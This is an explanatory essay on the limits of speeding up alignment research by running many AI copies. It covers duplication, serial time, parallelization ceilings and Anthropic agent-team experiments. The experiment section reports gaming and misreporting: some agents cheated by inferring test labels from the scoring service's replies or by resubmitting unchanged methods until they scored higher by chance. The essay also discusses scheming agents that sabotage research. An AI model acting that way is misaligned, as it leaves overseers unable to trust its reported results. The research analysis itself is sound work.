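# Compute and serial-time limits on scaling alignment research with many AI copies

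## The plan to multiply alignment researchers, and what could limit it

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment researchers say they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them. OpenAI, and later researchers at Anthropic, proposed addressing this shortage by building an automated alignment researcher (AAR), an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human help, and running many copies of it at once. The speedup from running ten or a thousand times as many copies depends on how the work can be divided, which steps have to wait for others, and what resources the work uses besides labour.

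*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides alignment work into empirical research (designing and running experiments), conceptual research (working out what to aim for and how to measure it) and direct work on making a particular AI system more aligned. Cotton-Barratt thinks empirical research most obviously fits the abilities that AI agents are now acquiring, and most claims about multiplying researchers are about this type of work.

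### From OpenAI's plan to Anthropic's agents

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced the plan on 5 July 2023. A new team under Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, had four years to find out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It would first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale the effort up. OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement.

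Leike explained the plan's appeal three weeks later, in Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He said recruiting AI scales much better than recruiting people because "all you need to do is buy more GPUs" (the chips that train and run AI models). He wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the team's tasks, which he equated with ten, a hundred or a thousand times the research output. In case AI progress became very fast, he wanted automated researchers that could do thousands of years' worth of work every week. Doing a thousand researcher-years of work in a week would take about 52,000 people.

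The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the group and reassigned the remaining 25 or so people, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). His sources said the team never received the promised compute.

Work on the plan continued after the team ended. In January 2026 Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the automated alignment researcher (AAR) was "in sight" and that Claude, Anthropic's model, already wrote almost all of the research code. In April *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues including Leike, suggested that thousands of AARs in parallel could "in principle" compress months of human research into hours. This was a long extrapolation from the report's experiments, which used teams of nine. In August Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated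 Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, cited the OpenAI announcement as a forerunner and set teams of five agents to work on faults such as deception and sycophancy.

### Trustworthy work and enough work

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorted the ways in which such a plan can fail. His milestone is AI labour that safely does alignment research at the level of top human experts. A developer may never get that far. The agents may lack the ability, or they may produce flawed work that nobody can tell from good work, or they may be scheming, which means that they sabotage or withhold research in order to gain power. But a developer may also reach the milestone and still do too little with it, for want of time, compute, staff or money. (Carlsmith allows for a grimmer case as well, in which no amount of expert-level research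 would be enough.)

Most of Carlsmith's essay concerns the first group of failures, those of trust and ability. He writes much less about shortages of time and resources, though he calls them extremely serious and admits, "I don't have fancy responses." *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which belongs to the debate about trust and ability, describes a programme in which each generation of agents works with people to study the next generation and has to arrive at a calibrated probability that the next one is not scheming.

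Even if the AI copies are honest and about as good as a competent human researcher, they may not get enough alignment research done before it is needed. Carlsmith worries that the same AI labour would also speed up capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems do more, or do the same with less compute. If alignment research still moves at the pace of scarce, slow humans while capabilities advance quickly, it won't be done in time. Leike, more hopefully, told Filan that because the alignment community is much smaller than the capabilities community, an equal amount of automation would help it more. That is plausible as far as labour goes, but it assumes that alignment teams could keep all the AI copies busy.

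The two questions overlap if people insist on checking the copies' work because they do not trust it. The checking takes human hours, which reduces the amount of research that gets done.

### The proportional claim

A copy is one running instance of a model. Inference compute is the computing power that runs the copies, and experiment compute is the computing power that trains and tests the models under study. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, inference for one agent cost roughly $4 an hour, while each method that an agent proposed was trained for about 30 minutes on an H200, a powerful data-centre GPU. Research labour is all the thinking and coding that people and copies supply, measured in human-researcher equivalents. The speed-up is the rate of research progress with the copies divided by the rate before the developer added them.

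Serial time is the calendar time taken by steps that cannot start until earlier ones finish. In Chen and colleagues' study, an agent building on its last result first had to wait for the half-hour of training to finish, however many other agents were at work. Leike told Filan that large pre-training runs, the first and most expensive stage of making a language model, usually take a few months. Even if an AI found a better way to train its successor, the successor would not be ready for months.

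In its strict form, the proportional claim is that if one copy moves the research forward at rate R, N copies move it forward at rate N × R. A project that takes one copy T days would then take N copies T/N days.

Leike's remark about buying GPUs comes close to this. Wen and colleagues are more careful in their sentence about months and hours, and their experiment shows why they had to be. Three months of one person's work is about 520 working hours. If the time needed fell in strict proportion to the number of copies, a thousand copies working at human speed would finish it in about half an hour. But a single fine-tuning run (further training of an existing model) in their experiment could take nearly two hours, even though the team had chosen small models partly to make experiments fast.

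Strict proportion holds only under three conditions:

- The work divides among the copies without duplication.
- No step has to wait for another.
- Every other input, such as machines, data and people's attention, grows along with the labour.

A hypothetical project shows how each can fail. A developer wants to stop a model from flattering its users and has ten experiments to run. Each experiment takes a copy half a day of thinking and coding, then half a day of training on one machine. A copy finishes one experiment before starting the next, so one copy with one machine needs ten days.

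Suppose that the experiments test ten unrelated training methods. Ten copies with ten machines finish in one day, a tenfold speed-up. But somebody has to assign each copy a different method. If each copy picks a method at random without consulting the others, they will test only about 6.5 different methods on average (10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰)). If they all pick the method that looks most promising, they will test that one method ten times.

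Real agents that work separately on the same task show a similar pattern. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), 20 such agents achieved between 60% and 94% of the gain from about 100 agents, compared with about 20% if gains were proportional to the number of agents. Duplication may not be the only reason, since the study counts the best score that any agent reaches, and some tasks may have had little room for further improvement.

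If each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, ten copies with ten machines still need ten days, because nine of them are idle at any moment. For example, the first method might make the model flatter users less but also make it curt, the second might try to fix the curtness, and so on. If each experiment has only two possible results, and the copies know both in advance, they can run all the possible follow-ups at once and finish in a day, but this takes 1,023 experiments instead of ten. Running follow-ups early does not work at all when an experiment starts from the model that the previous one trained.

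The condition about other inputs can fail even when the experiments are independent. If the ten copies share a single machine, they can do their half-day of coding in parallel, but they must then queue for training runs, and the last run ends after five and a half days. The developer has ten times the labour but finishes only 1.8 times as fast. Requiring one person to approve every result would create a similar queue.

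### More copies, faster copies, better copies

Adding copies is only one way to add research labour; AI systems can also become more capable or think faster. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe a near future that combines all three, with billions of AI agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything and think much faster. Forecasting AI's overall power may not require separating number, quality and speed, but forecasting the pace of research does, as the ten-experiment project shows.

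| Who does the work | Ten independent experiments | Ten experiments in a chain |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, one machine | 10 days | 10 days |
| Ten copies, ten machines | 1 day | 10 days |
| Ten copies, one machine | 5.5 days | 10 days |
| One copy that thinks ten times as fast, one machine | 5.5 days | 5.5 days |
| One copy that needs only four of the experiments, one machine | 4 days | 4 days |

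A faster copy shortens the chain, which nine extra copies at ordinary speed cannot do. It also has no colleagues' work to duplicate. But only the thinking speeds up. The ten training runs still take five days, so the chain cannot take less time than that. Conceptual research needs few or no training runs, so it should gain more from speed than empirical research.

*AIRA_2* (2026), a study of agents for AI research in general and not for alignment, gives a mathematical form to the difference between number and time. It models a team's score P, out of 100, from the number of agents N and the wall-clock time t:

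P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

and α, β and γ are constants. If the proportional claim were true, only the product N × t would matter, and a team could always make up for half the time with twice the agents. In this formula the exchange can be much worse. Suppose that a shorter deadline halves the logarithm that contains t. To keep the same score, the logarithm that contains N has to double, which means squaring βN + 1. If βN + 1 was 100, it has to become 10,000, and that takes about a hundred times as many agents. Diminishing returns were a requirement on the formula from the start, however, so it is a convenient description of how such teams behave and no independent proof that returns diminish.

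A better copy chooses its experiments well or learns more from each result. In the table, it skips six out of ten experiments, which saves machine time as well as days. One recent case suggests how much quality can matter. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had together solved Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematical problem, in a few days. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at the company, gave most of the credit to the strength of the underlying model and less than a tenth to the use of many agents, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* (2026). He did not know whether 1,000 agents would have done nearly as well, because OpenAI had found the comparison too expensive to run. Although this is one researcher's untested judgement, it is notable because a proof needs no training runs, so extra copies working on mathematics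 should rarely have to wait for experiments.

A developer can partly make up for weaker copies by running more of them. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike considers that research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth doing, may be hard to automate. One remedy he proposes is to let the models try many things, most of them uninteresting to anyone with better taste, and filter the findings afterwards. In the small project, that means running all ten experiments where a better copy would have run four. The six extra experiments do little harm while machines are idle, but once copies are waiting for machines, each one delays other work.

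## Diminishing returns to adding researchers in parallel

Even if machines were so plentiful that no copy ever had to queue for one, a thousand copies might do much less than a thousand times the work of one, because some of them would repeat what others were doing. Economists have long allowed for this loss among human researchers, and forecasters of automated AI research have borrowed their standard equation, which Charles Jones published in 1995:

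dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, or the stock of ideas, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. L is research labour, and the constant δ only sets the scale.

The exponent λ, called the duplication parameter, describes how progress at a given moment depends on the number of researchers working in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress. If it is below 1, they make less than twice the progress, an effect economists call "stepping on toes".

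The other parameter, β, describes how ideas get harder to find over time. If β were 0, a team of constant size would raise A by the same percentage every year. With β above 0, that percentage shrinks as A grows, however well the team divides its work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

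At the moment the number of researchers rises N-fold, A has not yet changed, so β does not affect the speed-up, which is N^λ.

| λ | Speed-up from twice the researchers | Speed-up from 1,000 times the researchers | Researchers needed for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 10 times as many |
| 0.75 | 1.7 | 178 | 22 times as many |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 32 | 100 times as many |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 8 | about 2,150 times as many |

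A laboratory that doubled its staff would have trouble telling whether λ was 0.75 or 0.5, because so many other things affect a year's progress. With a thousand times as many researchers, the rates of progress predicted by the two values differ by a factor of more than five.

After the increase, β does matter, because it affects how far the research gets. Multiplying L by N makes the whole course of research run N^λ times as fast, whatever the value of β. With λ at 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers get as far in one year as the original team would have in 32 years. How far that is depends on β. If the original team began by raising A at 10% a year, after 32 years it would have 4.2 times the original A if β is 1, and 2.5 times if β is 2.4. λ therefore determines how much calendar time a given increase in copies saves, which is what a developer short of time most needs to know.

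### Which values researchers use, and why λ is hard to measure

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4. It would be hard to distinguish these values from a λ of 1 and a β of 3.2 using growth figures alone, because the ratio of λ to β is nearly the same in both pairs.

Historical growth rates give the ratio λ/β, but not λ and β separately. Suppose that the number of researchers has grown at a steady rate g_L and technology at a steady rate g_A. For technology to keep growing at a steady rate, the extra researchers must exactly make up for ideas getting harder to find, so λ × g_L = β × g_A, or λ/β = g_A/g_L. Separating λ from β would require a case in which the number of researchers jumped while the stock of ideas hardly changed, but usually both have grown slowly together. The data are also thin. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns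 to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which surveys methods for estimating such equations, warns that software research rarely has frequent measurements over time.

A is also awkward to measure, because technology has no natural unit. If one economist counts an advance as a doubling of A and another counts it as a quadrupling, they will estimate different values of β from the same history.

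Much of the literature uses only the ratio λ/β, because it determines whether progress from automated AI research would accelerate. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research group Forethought in 2025, gives the usual argument that better algorithms let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, those researchers find still better algorithms, and this loop may outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In the simplest version, where the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A, progress accelerates if λ/β is above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the same ratio, which it calls the "return to R&D", as one factor in its condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

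Tadepalli estimates the return to software research at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He divides the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, both in logarithms (0.92 by 0.86). AI efficiency here means the research output per unit of computing power on tasks already automated, and he puts its growth at about 2.5-fold a year. He measures research effort by staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The earlier estimates he lists include 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

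These numbers don't determine the immediate speed-up from adding more copies. A ratio of 1.07 is equally consistent with a λ of 1 and a β of 0.93, or a λ of 0.3 and a β of 0.28. Multiplying the number of researchers by a thousand would speed up research a thousandfold if λ is 1, but only about eightfold if λ is 0.3.

Some forecasts estimate the speed-up directly, without using λ. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that fully automated AI research would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The estimate draws on surveys of AI researchers, a list of specific gains that automation could bring, and a simple economic model. Some of that evidence concerns shortages of compute, so one cannot infer λ from the result. The forecast is for capabilities research, and alignment research has no agreed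 measure of A for repeating these calculations.

Experiments with AI agents avoid some of the problems with historical data because the experimenter chooses the team size. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, going from 20 separate agents to about 100 increased the gain by 6% to 67%, which would correspond to a λ of about 0.04 to 0.32. These figures probably underestimate λ. The larger group had advanced further and so faced harder improvements, an effect that β measures, and the agents could not share what they had tried.

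### A ceiling on useful effort

These calculations all treat λ as constant, but it can fall as copies are added. When the copies in the ten-experiment project pick their methods at random, ten copies test about 6.5 methods, which gives a λ of 0.81. A hundred copies test practically all ten methods. The second tenfold increase in copies therefore adds only 54% to the number of methods tested, and the exponent for that step is 0.19. Increasing the number of copies to a thousand adds practically nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a similar effect on a larger scale, with research becoming less parallelizable as the number of AI researchers grows.

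*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) makes a general objection to treating λ as constant. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, points out that with a constant λ above zero, a large enough team can achieve any rate of progress. With a λ of 0.3, a millionfold speed-up would still be possible, but it would take 10^20 times as many researchers.

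Trammell finds this implausible and asks the reader to imagine trying to speed up production at a robot factory. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to identify possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but until they have one, hiring more people does not remove the wait.

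He therefore adds "parallelization technology," an input that earlier growth models left out. It is whatever lets researchers divide their work, do it in parallel, coordinate it and combine the results. His example is Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. Effective research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw research inputs or the parallelization technology.

One way to put this into Jones's equation is to write P for the parallelization ceiling, the largest amount of research effort that present tools can use productively at once, and to replace L with the smaller of L and P:

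dA/dt = δ min(L, P)^λ A^(1−β)

While L is below P, the speed-up is the same as in the original equation. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and that present tools can absorb 100 times today's research labour. A hundredfold increase in labour then gives a tenfold speed-up, as before. Thousandfold and millionfold increases also give a tenfold speed-up, whereas the original equation gives a 32-fold speed-up for the thousandfold increase.

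Trammell thinks the ceiling can rise. Better tools might one day let engineers rebuild the factory very quickly, and he suspects that in the past parallelization technology usually improved fast enough that the shortage of researchers limited progress more. Automation could reverse that by making the supply of researchers grow much faster than it ever has.

What follows for an intelligence explosion depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

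- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs, the conventional result survives.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth does not keep accelerating.

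The modified equation reproduces these cases. Technology has no natural unit, so one can choose a unit in which β equals λ. The growth rate of A is then proportional to (min(L, P)/A)^λ, so growth accelerates only while effective effort rises faster than A. As an example, let λ be 0.5, and let the number of copies start at the ceiling and quadruple each time A doubles. If the ceiling also quadruples, the growth rate rises by 41% with every doubling of A. If the ceiling only triples, the growth rate rises by 22%. If it doubles, the growth rate stays constant, and if it rises by less than that, growth slows.

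Past growth rates can still rule out an explosion on fixed inputs. In Trammell's model, as in the conventional one, there will be no such explosion if algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown. If they have improved faster, as Forethought's 2025 argument holds, the conventional model predicts an explosion, but in Trammell's the outcome also depends on how quickly the ceiling rises, which has not been measured. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a related limit, arguing that super-exponential progress would probably end once the time for one turn of the feedback loop can't be shortened any further.

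A developer could not run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result, because there are too many. Trammell calculates that even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with ten trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and storing them all with present technology would need a structure far larger than light could cross in the age of the universe. Real researchers would try only promising settings, but working out which ones are promising often depends on earlier results. Some steps within an experiment also have to wait for others, however many machines are free.

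Trammell's case against unlimited parallelism is strong, but his example of ten minutes at a factory is extreme, and he does not estimate how many copies could usefully work in parallel. A limit of a billion copies would not affect a developer who can afford ten thousand, but a limit of fifty would rule out most of the plan to multiply alignment researchers.

The ceiling also matters for how a developer might split its copies between capabilities and alignment. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), which keeps λ constant, models a developer moving part of its automated workforce from capabilities research to other work such as safety. In the model, moving a fixed share only delays the explosion. Moving half the workforce makes the wait 2^λ times as long, or 41% longer if λ is 0.5. Turning the explosion into ordinary exponential growth would require moving a growing share of the workforce,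 reaching 47% by the time AI is ten times as capable as today and 85% by the time it is a thousand times as capable.

If there is a ceiling on how many copies capabilities research can use, a developer with more copies than that can give the surplus to alignment without slowing capabilities. Alignment research then gets more labour, but no extra time in which to use it.

### Measuring the ceiling with growing teams of agents

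Trammell proposes giving larger and larger populations of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each population makes in a fixed period. This could show when additional agents mostly repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far investment in those tools can move that point.

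He warns that the experiment has to separate the diminishing returns to parallel work from the growing difficulty of further improvements, which again means telling λ from β. Jones's equation suggests doing this by comparing how long teams of different sizes take to reach the same milestone. The teams then face the same range of difficulty, so β cancels out. If one agent takes 64 hours to reach a certain training speed and 64 agents take eight hours, the speed-up is eight, and λ is 0.5. If 640 agents also take eight hours, the speed-up has reached a ceiling.

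*The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, the paper behind Trammell's report, suggests another test, which uses the record of past improvements to NanoGPT. Some improvements may work equally well with or without the others, in which case different researchers could have found them at the same time. Others may help only when combined with an earlier improvement, and those probably had to come in order.

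NanoGPT suits such tests because everyone agrees on what counts as progress, and a computer can measure it in minutes or hours. Some alignment problems now share these features, including the faults that Chen and colleagues asked their agents to reduce. A value of λ measured on these problems would be a poor guide to work without a score, such as deciding what it would mean for a very capable system to be honest.

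### Do alignment researchers stack?

One would most expect work of that kind to show the pattern that Nate Soares describes. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, claims that alignment researchers do not "stack". He argues that a strong researcher who joins starts a new direction instead of speeding up an existing one, so ten strong researchers produce ten research programmes, each moving at the pace of one person.

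Having each researcher pursue a different line of work can hold back progress as much as duplication does. If solving the problem takes thirty years of one person's work along a single line, ten people on ten lines will still need thirty years. This would be a serious difficulty for the plan to run many AI copies, which relies on their combined labour achieving something that a few people could not finish in time.

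One reply is that the best of many separate research directions is likely to be better than the best of a few. If each direction has an independent 1% chance of solving a problem, ten directions have about a 10% chance that at least one succeeds, and a hundred have a 63% chance. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which asks how to tell whether a single large project would be enough to build human-level AI, similarly argues that ambitious research in general is bound to meet unforeseen obstacles. Having several approaches to try in parallel therefore makes progress less vulnerable to any one failure and makes a large budget more useful.

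The value of trying more research directions in parallel depends on how unequal the directions are. If their quality is normally distributed, the best of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a thousand is 3.2 above it, so a hundred times as many researchers produce only a modest improvement. The gain can be large if a few directions are vastly better than the rest. If quality follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, for example, the best of a thousand is on average about 28 times as good as a random pick. Research may well be like this, with most ideas leading nowhere and a handful transforming a field.

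The reply holds only if somebody can recognise the best result. This is easy when a score shows which result is best. In conceptual work, another strong researcher may need months to judge whether a new direction is any good, so judging a thousand of them would take a great deal of work. Trying more directions also doesn't produce a successful result sooner, unless the direction that succeeds happens to be a shorter route.

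Another reply is that Soares may be describing a young field. Newcomers can only join an existing programme if its problems are stated clearly enough that one person can solve a problem and another can use the answer. A young field has few such problems, so able people have little choice but to start their own programmes. As methods and shared problems accumulate, more researchers should be able to build on each other's work. Empirical alignment research has already moved in this direction, since several teams can now try to reduce the same fault in the same model and compare their scores, but it is less clear that conceptual research has.

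Whether many AI copies can usefully work on one research programme depends largely on why human researchers start new directions instead of joining existing ones. If strong researchers do this because they prefer their own ideas or want credit for them, the reason may not apply to copies, and a developer can assign a thousand of them to one programme. But if they do it because nobody knows how to divide the problem into parts, the copies' obedience won't help, since the developer won't have parts to assign them.

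### How copies differ from people

Copies have some advantages over human colleagues. As Trammell notes, a new instance can start with the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and context as an experienced one. A human recruit needs years of education and then months of settling in, during which existing staff must spend time teaching. Copies can also share code, experiment logs and results in forms that other copies can use directly. They will presumably not leave to found a rival company, and some growth models treat this retention as a large benefit. Trammell expects the switch from human to machine researchers to produce a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together.

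Coordination takes more work as the team grows. Suppose each copy writes one page a day about what it has tried. If ten copies all read one another's pages, they read 90 pages a day in total, but a thousand copies read 999,000. The copies can read that much, but doing so uses inference compute. They can save most of that compute by reading summaries, or by working in groups that seldom communicate with one another, but then some results will reach the copies that need them late or not at all.

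A more worrying difference is that copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. In experiments, teams of alignment agents have already converged on similar proposals. Trammell calls the current lack of diversity a severe limitation. He writes that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Correlation between copies could greatly reduce the benefit of running more of them. Suppose again that the quality of the copies' attempts follows a bell curve, and that three quarters of the variance comes from something they all share, such as a blind spot in the model. Running more copies cannot improve the shared part, because it is the same for every copy. Only the remaining quarter differs from copy to copy, so the best of a thousand attempts lies 1.6 standard deviations above the mean instead of 3.2, the same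 as the best of twelve fully independent researchers.

Sharing information is one of the copies' great advantages, though it can also make them more likely to pursue the same ideas. With a shared log, each copy can see what the others have done, so fewer will repeat an experiment by accident. But if they all see the same early success and share the same judgement, they may all drop their own work to pursue it. A developer could keep some groups apart for a while and combine their findings later, accepting some repeated work to get more varied ideas.

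Trammell thinks diversity could eventually become another advantage of machines, since developers can alter an artificial neural network much more freely than anyone can alter a brain. A developer might build a team more varied than a human team of the same size by fine-tuning instances differently or letting them keep learning from different experiences. The instances would then be more like a group of different researchers, but they would have to communicate information that identical copies would already share.

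## What teams of AI alignment researchers have shown so far

In the two Anthropic experiments mentioned earlier, several copies did alignment research together. In April 2026 Wen and colleagues gave nine agents one open problem. In August Chen and colleagues gave teams of five agents ten known faults in small models, one fault per team. In both experiments a computer could score every attempt, so the results concern the part of alignment research that is easiest to automate.

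### Nine agents on weak-to-strong supervision

Weak-to-strong supervision is the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model as the teacher. It stands in for a problem alignment researchers expect to face later, when people must train AI systems that know more than their trainers. In the April experiment, a language model with half a billion parameters taught one with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer.

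The weak model labelled the training examples, often wrongly, and the agents looked for ways to train the strong model on those labels so that it would outperform the weak model. The strong model can do this because it already has relevant knowledge from its earlier training, and a good method can bring that knowledge out.

The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy after training on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

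Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels. A student that reaches 65% then has a PGR of 0.25.

Two human researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

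Each agent had an isolated computing environment in which it could write code, train models and analyse results. It sent its predictions to a scoring service, posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded its code for the others. Wen and colleagues did not prescribe a workflow, because agents had done worse in earlier trials when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. The sequence made agents plan and run a full training experiment for an untested hunch that they could have checked first with a small test.

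Some of the methods the agents found are simple. One trains only on the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the way the strong model internally groups the examples, and it reached a PGR of 0.75. Another trains first on the examples the weak model was most confident about and then on all of them, and it reached 0.68. Two of the agents' methods were also tested on mathematics and coding data. The best method worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics. A trial of one method on a production model gave no gain beyond the noise.

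The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 compares two human researchers with nine agents, so it doesn't show how much nine agents improve on one. The humans only tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones. If the humans worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the agents' total. The lowest-scoring of the five methods the report describes in detail reached 0.62, so a single agent might also have beaten the humans. Nobody ran one agent for five days, or for the 33 days it would need to work 800 hours.

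### Idea diversity and shared findings

In the April experiment, Wen and colleagues tested one way of organising a team by comparing two teams of nine agents. Each agent in the directed team started with a different, loosely worded research direction, while agents in the undirected team chose their own. The directed team improved much faster and ended with a higher PGR.

To see why, the authors measured how varied the agents' ideas were. They had Claude sort every proposed idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training (in which a model learns from its own predictions), data filtering and ensembles. At each step they calculated the Shannon entropy of the families that the agents were then working on:

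H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of agents working on family i. With nine agents, H is 0 if all work on the same family, about 1 bit if five work on one family and four on another, and 3.2 bits if each works on a different family.

In the undirected team, entropy soon fell sharply as the agents converged on a few families of ideas, especially self-training, even though they could read one another's findings. The directed team's ideas stayed varied. The undirected team's convergence looks like the duplication that economists describe among human researchers. Giving agents different directions appears to be an easy remedy, since writing nine loose directions takes very little work.

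The remedy might not work for a thousand agents, because somebody would have to write a thousand useful directions. In an earlier trial, the researchers had Claude generate a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents did much worse with it. The pool leaned heavily towards a few families of ideas, again including self-training. More rounds of sampling and debate reduced this skew but didn't eliminate it. Many of the ideas also sounded sensible but failed in practice, and agents that had committed to them wasted compute.

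The authors also tried three ways of sharing findings:

- The agents searched a central database by keyword.
- The agents put their questions to a search tool that was meant to explore the database more deeply.
- The system copied every finding into each agent's own environment, where the agent could browse freely.

Copying everything worked best. With the search tool, agents still typed something close to keywords, so they found only what they already knew to look for. Browsing let them come across useful results they would never have searched for. These comparisons come from development runs that were not repeated at full scale, and copying everything would be harder in a much larger team.

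### Five agents on each of ten faults

Chen and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and a wider set of ten faults, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. The models being repaired had two to seven billion parameters.

Before each run, four agents surveyed the published research on the fault. Five other agents, the alignment agents, then worked in parallel until their progress levelled off, for at most 48 hours. In each round an agent read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, chose a method and described it in a short paper. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the small model. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted the scored result for the others. The ten teams proposed 1,601 methods.

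Each method is scored by the share of "headroom" it closes, where headroom is the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. Raising a model's score from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, closes 75% of the headroom. The final score is the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, so a method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero. Methods were rejected if they clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

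The best methods closed 96% of the headroom for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), 82% for deception, 67% for jailbreaks and 26% for sycophancy. On another benchmark that the agents never saw, each team's top method beat the untrained model, and the gains carried over to somewhat larger models. In both studies, some agents raised their scores by cheating, for example by working out test labels from the scoring service's replies or by resubmitting an unchanged method until it scored higher by chance, so the raw scores should be discounted somewhat.

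To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults, from 28 researchers. The researchers had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had published on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours per idea, and Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas for them. On all seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The team of agents took 6.4 hours on average to do this, or about 32 agent-hours, which cost roughly $130 in inference. The researchers received $150 an hour.

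The paper does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw a score and so could not revise their ideas, while the agents could revise theirs dozens of times. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. A researcher who had seen that result might have fixed their idea quickly. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards.

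The number of attempts alone could produce a large gap. If the quality of human and agent ideas followed the same bell curve, the best of four human ideas would lie about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, and the best of 150 agent ideas about 2.6. The comparison therefore shows that a team of agents can test many methods cheaply, but not whether its typical idea is better than a researcher's.

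The study also tested how much the agents gained from one another's results. On sycophancy, a team with the usual forum and leaderboard closed 23.3% of the headroom over its first 150 scored methods, while a team without them closed 17.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeating a run could change the score by more than this difference. In the same tests, a team with a survey prepared in advance but no internet access closed 29.4%. Removing the internet appeared to help about as much as removing the forum and leaderboard appeared to hurt, which suggests that chance could account for either result.

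### Why assigned directions helped in one study and not the other

The April result suggests that a developer should give each copy a different direction, but the August study gives little support for this. Chen and colleagues gave each of 30 teams one human idea to share as a starting point, and these teams did about as well as 30 teams that chose their own direction.

A follow-up experiment tested variety more directly, on jailbreaks. Seven teams received no human idea, seven received one idea for the whole team, and seven received five different ideas, one per agent. The three groups' average scores were too close to distinguish, though the teams with no human idea scored slightly higher. Teams with five different ideas started with more variety (1.9 bits of entropy out of a possible 3, against 1.5 for teams that shared an idea), but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods per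 team, or four per agent. In the second half of the runs, all three groups were near 0.4 bits.

Neither study tested why the results differ, so the explanations that follow are conjectures.

The April advantage may have been partly luck. Wen and colleagues compared only one directed team with one undirected team, and a team's score is that of its best agent, so a single lucky agent could have decided the outcome. The August test on jailbreaks used seven teams of each kind. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the collapse in entropy, which involved most of the undirected team and also occurred in the August teams.

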